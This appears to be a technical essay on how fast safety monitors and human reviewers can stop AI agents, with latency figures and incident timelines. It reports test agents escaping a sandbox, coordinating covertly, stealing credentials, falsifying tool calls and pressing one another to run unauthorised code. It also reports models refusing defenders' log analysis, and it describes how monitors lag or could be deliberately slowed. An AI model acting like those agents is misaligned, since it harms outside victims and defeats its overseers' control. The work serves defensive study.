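| One-token classifier, *Persona Guardrail* | 57–61 ms (90th percentile) | 0.6 m |
| Verdict on text, *Protect* | 65 ms (median) | 0.7 m |
| ResponseGuard | 68 ms | 0.7 m |
| Roadside guard | 118 ms (95th percentile) | 1.2 m |
| Statistical classifier, *Reflex-Guard* | 326 ms (99th percentile) | 3.3 m |
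| Language model as judge, *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 s (mean) | 12 m |
| Guard that reasons in writing | about 10 s (median) | 100 m |

Small differences in the table mean little, because the hardware and text lengths differed and the figure for *Persona Guardrail* excludes network time. The percentiles matter more. *Reflex-Guard*'s classifier took 53 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1 percent of its checks took six times as long. An agent that makes 200 decisions an hour would meet about two such delays in that hour, and a loop with little margin has to tolerate both.

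A faster check can be more accurate than a slower one. The reasoning guard generated about 238 tokens per verdict, while ResponseGuard judged models' answers better in a 150th of the time. ResponseGuard did worse on images, where it raised too many false alarms. The roadside guard's classifier missed 2.0 percent of unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of safe ones.

### Checking text as it appears

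A monitor can also work while the model is still writing. *SentGuard* (2026) checks answers sentence by sentence. If an answer has $N$ tokens in $n$ sentences, the model writes $v$ tokens per second and each check takes $D$ seconds, then pausing after every sentence gives a total time of

$$\frac{N}{v} + nD.$$

If the model writes the next sentence during the check, the total is

$$\frac{N}{v} + (n-1)\max\!\left(0,\; D-\frac{N}{nv}\right) + D.$$

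The average answer in the test had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and checking each piece took 36 milliseconds. At 48 tokens per second, the model writes such an answer in 3.3 seconds. Pausing for each check adds 0.58 seconds. Running each check while the model writes the next piece adds only 0.04 seconds, because the check ends long before the next piece does. A judge that needed 1.2 seconds per piece would fall behind and add 16 seconds, even if it ran while the model was writing.

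Checking early lets the program cut off a bad answer before the model has finished it. An agent gains less from this, since it needs the complete command anyway and a single check at the end would add the same 36 milliseconds.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) applies the idea to single tokens by dividing the time per verdict by the time per token. If this ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the user sees the next token. All the guards tested kept pace on average. If the ratio stays above 1, the backlog grows. At 21 milliseconds per token and 30 per verdict, for example, the monitor is 9 seconds behind after 1,000 tokens. *PGuard* (2026) avoids running a separate model for this first check by using a classifier that reads the internal state the main model already computes for each token. The classifier can also score only a sample of the tokens to reduce computation further.

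### A fast filter before a slow reviewer

Designers often put a quick check first and run a slow one only when the quick one flags a problem. *PGuard* supports this arrangement, and *Agent-Sentry* measured its effect. Agent-Sentry's first two layers take less than 10 milliseconds per run, and its slow check, a judge that takes 1.2 seconds per call, is used for only 3.1 percent of decisions. The average delay is 0.073 seconds per run, compared with 2.4 seconds if the judge checked every action.

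This average is misleading for a control loop. Most decisions wait a few milliseconds, but about one in 32 waits more than a second, and the loop has to stay stable during that wait. The filter also selects unusual situations, which may be the ones that leave the least time to respond.

In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a language model approves actions in the user's place. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no approval. For other actions, the model first answers yes or no with one token, then reasons at length only about those it would block. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports how this second stage affects accuracy.

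| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The slow stage reviews only the actions the filter blocks, so it can release them but can't catch anything the filter missed. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter alone would block 9 of the 10 dangerous actions among 10,000, along with about 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would block 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Adding the slow stage would therefore let through one more dangerous action but prevent about 810 needless interruptions. The 17 percent comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be between about 9 and 30 percent.

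To catch more, the thorough reviewer would have to examine actions that the filter allowed. Making the agent wait for each review would delay every action, so it makes sense to run the reviewer alongside the agent and use it for harm that someone can still undo.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex reduces the number of checks with a *sandbox*, a closed area where the agent can do little damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved 713. In tests with artificial cases, this reviewer stopped 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of actions caused by planted instructions. Trębacz and colleagues track the delay that the reviews add but give no figure for it.

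### People as monitors

A person who approves each action is also a blocking monitor, but their accuracy falls as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks, and one of the permission prompts they saw contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automatic check caught 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

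The testers were not working on projects of their own, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But real users also approve 97 percent of such prompts. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so fewer and larger questions seem to get more attention.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found people more alert, though they still approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Other participants wrote rules in advance, which can be applied almost instantly when the agent acts. In the first randomised sample of 94 people, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking each time did.

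Asking a person to approve more actions can lower safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that a guard that sends the reviewer 500 actions a day can do worse than one that sends five. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that human approval of every action is already under strain, and cites Microsoft's argument that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions.

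Researchers have studied the accuracy of human reviewers more than their speed. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends faster automatic approval because overhead around tool calls takes up a noticeable part of a session. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms measure how long approvals take and how many actions an agent completes before a person takes over. An agent that takes 0.19 actions per second completes about 12 before a supervisor who needs one minute to react can stop it.

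### How soon laboratories look

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors its most capable models during training and testing. Classifiers run on every token and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. In the most serious cases, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

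At the rate above, a single agent can take about 690 actions in an hour. The real number could be higher, since *Held While Waiting* found that agents in real use wait less than its test agent did. The hour is also a target, and it starts only when the system has noticed something. By the condition derived earlier, an arrangement like this protects only against harm that takes hours to become irreversible, so the isolation of the training environments has to prevent any faster harm.

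An earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to IT Brief UK. If a session lasted six hours, its first action could be six and a half hours old when reviewed. Such a review comes too late to stop the session, but it can lead to repairs and better safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company extended its offline monitoring, which also works after the fact, to most internal use of agents. Anthropic also built a classifier for some risky training environments.

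### Approvals that go out of date

Even a blocking monitor approves an action only for the state it examined. If that state changes before the action takes effect, the approval may no longer be valid. Programmers call this the *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. For example, a bank agent might confirm an account number in a document, then pay after someone has edited the document.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study the gap in language model agents. They judged by hand that a change between tool calls could spoil 56 of 66 office, travel and banking tasks, each of which needs at least two calls. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that later work found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

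A slow monitor widens the gap. If other people or programs change a file at random moments, $\lambda$ times per second on average, the probability of a change during a gap of $g$ seconds is

$$1-e^{-\lambda g}.$$

If a file changes once a minute on average, the chance that it changes between the check and the action is 2.8 percent for a gap of 1.7 seconds, 15 percent for a reasoning guard that takes 10 seconds, and over 99 percent for an approval that takes five minutes. These odds apply only to accidental changes, because an attacker would choose the moment deliberately.

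Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences. Rewording the user's request reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53. An automatic detector found only 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences, and 14 percent when it ran on the agent's own plans. Merging the two tools into one worked much better. It cut the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer has to read the first result before it calls the second tool. This works only if the merged tool can test the condition without the model's judgement. All three defences together lowered the share of vulnerable runs from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three tasks.

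An older remedy, used in databases, is to act only if the record hasn't changed since the check started. The program notes the record's version at the start of the check, then compares versions and acts in a single step. If the version has changed, the program asks for a new check. When changes occur at random, this takes $e^{\lambda g}$ attempts on average. For the file that changes once a minute, that is 1.2 attempts with the 10-second guard but about 150 with the five-minute approval. A file that changes this often needs either a faster check or a lock that stops anyone else from changing it until the check is over.

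### Inputs that slow the check

A language model's input affects how much it writes, and therefore how long it takes, as the reasoning times for easier and harder mathematics problems showed. The reasoning guard described above needs about 42 milliseconds per token, so a text that led it to write 2,000 tokens instead of 238 would delay the agent for 84 seconds. A long, ambiguous log could cause this delay by accident, and an attacker could try to cause it deliberately.

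If several agents share a monitor, one slow case delays the others. In the simplest model of a queue, a check that takes $s$ seconds on average, with $\lambda$ requests arriving per second, takes

$$\frac{s}{1-\lambda s}$$

seconds including the wait. A judge that needs 1.2 seconds and is busy half the time returns its verdicts after 2.4 seconds. If its answers become 60 percent longer, this rises to 9.6 seconds.

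The one-token classifier in *Persona Guardrail* is hard to slow down, because its output can't grow and the program limits its input to 4,096 tokens. A monitor that reasons needs a deadline and a limit on its output, and separate quotas for each user keep one user's requests from delaying everyone else's. The designer must also decide what happens when the monitor misses its deadline. If the action is irreversible, it should be refused, although anyone who can slow the monitor can then halt the agent.

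### When stopping is dangerous

Halting a file edit does no harm because the file stays as it was, but an aircraft keeps flying when its controller does not act. A fallback action therefore has to suit the system being controlled and start early enough to work.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues simulated a vehicle that a language model steers around obstacles at constant speed in *From Refusal to Recovery*. One monitor ended the run whenever it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. This gave the lowest crash rate, because the simulation stopped just before each collision, but the vehicle reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. Adding a policy that steered away from danger hardly helped, because the monitor looked only one step ahead and often predicted a crash too late for the vehicle to avoid it.

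Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to estimate

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,\ell(s_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the distance to failure and $\pi$ stands for any way of acting from state $s$ onwards. $V$ is the smallest distance the system will reach even if it does everything possible to avoid failure. If an action would make $V$ negative, the monitor substitutes a safer one. When the trained policy chose every action, the vehicle reached its goal in 77 percent of runs and failed in 19 percent. GPT-5, which Pandya and colleagues prompted to do the same job with minimal reasoning, managed 40 and 59 percent. The training requires a simulator that shows which outcomes are unsafe, and few software agents have one.

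The shopping test shows how early a task can become impossible. An agent had to bring a cart of seven items worth $469.89 below a budget of $50 by removing at most five. A small model removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The total fell each time, so checking each step on its own would have found nothing wrong. But with two removals left, the cheapest cart it could still reach cost $50.99. In the timing condition, $n$ must therefore refer to the action after which no fallback can help, which may come well before the harm.

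### Halting and resuming

OpenAI's trajectory monitor can pause a session, and the user can resume it after a false alarm. If a program makes both decisions, it is a controller with two commands and a delay, and it can oscillate like the server cluster described earlier. Suppose a monitor pauses an agent when the load on a shared database rises above 70 percent and resumes it when the load falls below that. The load rises by half a percentage point per second while the agent works and falls at the same rate during a pause. If each switch comes 60 seconds late, the load swings between 40 and 100 percent every four minutes, and at the top of each swing the database has no capacity left for other users. Slowing the agent enough to keep the load level would avoid the repeated pauses.

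Pauses are worse if the plant needs the agent to keep it stable. If deviations double every 2 seconds, a 10-second pause for a slow check multiplies them by 32. If the plant can't recover from a deviation of 1 metre, it can't survive the pause once the deviation exceeds about 3 centimetres. A simple controller therefore has to take over during the pause, as in the Simplex architecture.

A limit on the number of blocks can end the cycle. Codex stops after repeated denials, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The false alarm rate determines how soon harmless work reaches the 20-block limit. At Anthropic's rate of 0.4 percent, this takes 5,000 checked actions on average, or about seven hours at one action every 5.2 seconds. With the fast filter alone, it would take 235 actions, or about 20 minutes.

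## Incidents: how long detection and intervention took

Measured latencies cover only the automatic part of a check. In real incidents, people also had to understand the alarm and decide what to do, which often took far longer. The best records come from automated trading, where regulators can reconstruct a failure almost to the second. The trading programs below followed fixed rules and were not language models, so these cases are evidence about how people and safeguards cope with a fast program, but provide little evidence about how a language model would behave.

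### A five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly investigated it. They published their final findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

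The regulators traced the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on a share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the trader's program, which sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The program therefore measured volume once a minute, and it sold faster if a falling price made others trade more.

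It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover.

The pause did not stop the program, which ran until 2:51. Since the program finished its order within 20 minutes, it must have sold about 40,000 contracts after the pause, at more than twice its earlier rate, while prices were rising. The pause therefore can't have worked by removing the seller. It may have given buyers time to return, but there is no way to test this.

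Many traders were also looking at old prices. For more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, while the delay on its private feeds averaged 8 milliseconds. ForexLive (2010) attributes the loss of $862 billion in share value to these delays. But the large seller had started selling 12 minutes earlier, so the late quotes can at most have made the crash worse.

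### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. An old program on that server kept sending orders because it no longer received the count of shares already traded, even though another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete.

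At 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's system began sending staff emails that named the fault. It sent 97, but they were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to an automatic stop. The positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second and reached about $6.65 billion, so a working stop could have acted within about a second. Knight already had automatic stops for some strategies of one trading group.

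Knight's staff monitored trading on a screen that did not show the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run the old program too, and the losses grew faster. Staff could have disconnected the system from the market without diagnosing the problem, but Knight had no procedure specifying when to do so.

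### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through an internal server meant for downloading software, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

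OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who handled the incident in early July did not know about the message board or its significance.

On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the download server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents kept their access until they overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC, about three hours after the start of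 the first runs that Wijk and colleagues studied.

The agents obtained the first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 16:07 they were running commands there, and at 00:50 on Monday they were downloading private source code. Hugging Face locked them out later that day. It recovered a log of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That averages about 163 actions an hour.

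The number of actions agents take is a poor measure of the damage they do. At about 01:30 on 12 July, more than a day before the lockout, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents took database passwords that afternoon and the source code that night.

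Commercial AI models also refused to analyse the attack logs for the defenders because the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and did in hours work that would usually take days, but it does not report how much time it lost to the refusals.

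OpenAI's own systems were still under attack a week later. On 19 July, a security alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, three minutes after an agent solved its assigned task.

OpenAI has since adopted the two 30-minute targets described in the previous section. If staff had met both on 19 July, the pause would have come by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. This assumes staff could have identified the right runs by then, but they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is still building a tool that halts every run of a given kind.

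A response time of half an hour would be too slow for some of the agents' decisions. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

The table divides each response into the time before the first warning and the time from that warning to the intervention.

| Incident | Onset to first warning | Warning to intervention | What happened before the intervention | Could anyone undo the harm? |
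|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures market, 2010 | 13 min | None (automatic) | The program sold about 35,000 contracts | Prices recovered, but completed trades did not reverse themselves |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Warning came 89 min before trading opened | About 2 h 15 min | Over 4 million trades | No, Knight lost over $460 million |
| OpenAI's download server, June 2026 | At most 28 h | 8 days | Agents held administrator rights | Mostly, by rebuilding the server |
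| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Up to 2 days | Up to 2 days (2.4 days in all) | Agents copied passwords, data and source code | Partly: new passwords, but no way to recall the copies |
| OpenAI's research cluster, July 2026 | 6 days | 5 h 34 min | Agents read 956 secrets | Partly, by replacing secrets and rebuilding the cluster |

For the research cluster, the onset is the moment on 13 July when agents forged administrator credentials that they or others could reuse. Faster detection would have mattered most in that incident. At Knight and on the download server, most of the delay came after the first warning, and a faster monitor would only have added another warning that people could have overlooked or misjudged.

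### Noticing and telling

The entry for Hugging Face is vague because the accounts differ. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, says the attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it. Both could be true if the first alerts came on Saturday and nobody understood them until Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* supports this reading. It reports that the company's system failed to raise the alerts' severity or connect them during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

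Most of the ten days in the Tom's Hardware headline were a delay in detection. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after the agents took the first secrets from Hugging Face. OpenAI needed about one more day to connect the two events, and told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face made its own public disclosure three days after the lockout.

That disclosure did not help OpenAI notice sooner. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The companies connected the attack to the agents three days later, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced.

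Late detection and late disclosure do different damage. Hugging Face had closed the breach by 20 July, so hearing from OpenAI a day earlier would have changed little for the company. If OpenAI had noticed the agents finding working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, it could have stopped the runs or warned Hugging Face before the break-in. Late disclosure does more harm when the victim doesn't know about the breach, because stolen passwords keep working until someone replaces them.

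### Whether faster review would have helped

These cases show that a program can do serious harm before anyone stops it. Whether a faster review would have prevented the harm depends on what the reviewers would have done.

OpenAI states that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the incident isn't an independent test of the monitoring. For its investigation, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, it should do well on this incident. A page also helps only if the person who receives it makes the right decision. On 27 June, staff had an alert and traced it to the right run, but they let the run continue.

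Other changes might have made speed less important. In early experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1 percent of its previous level when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex, instead of the sparse research set-up. The tasks also contributed. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or letting agents give up on them, might have prevented much of the search for ways to cheat.

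Better isolation would also have helped, because all the agents shared a server with internet access. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the software installation at Knight could have prevented the whole event. None of these measures requires a fast monitor.

These safeguards could still fail, and the agents repeatedly found flaws in software that OpenAI had trusted. When they do fail, a monitor is the remaining defence, and its reaction time is limited as described in the previous section. When several safeguards fail in the same incident, we cannot tell from the incident how much each would have helped if it had worked.

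The records are also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. At least 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, though as far as they could tell this happened only in small tests. They left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and warn that it made errors. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its response from their review, so the times of OpenAI's alerts and decisions come from the company's own account.

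### The cases nobody publishes

Public incidents can make intervention look slower than it usually is, because a monitor that stops an agent at its first harmful action leaves little to report. Suppose monitors stop 990 of 1,000 harmful attempts within a minute and take two days to stop the other ten. If only those ten become public, the average response time in the public record is two days. The 2010 pause is a rare published example of an intervention that may have worked, and it is public because the crash around it was so large.

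The record can also make monitoring look better than it is, because it omits harm that nobody notices. Publication also depends partly on events elsewhere. Anthropic and Meta did not disclose that their models had hacked real systems during testing until the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such events systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Measuring how often review comes in time would also require logging the attempts that monitors stopped, with the times of the first harmful action, the first warning and the stop.
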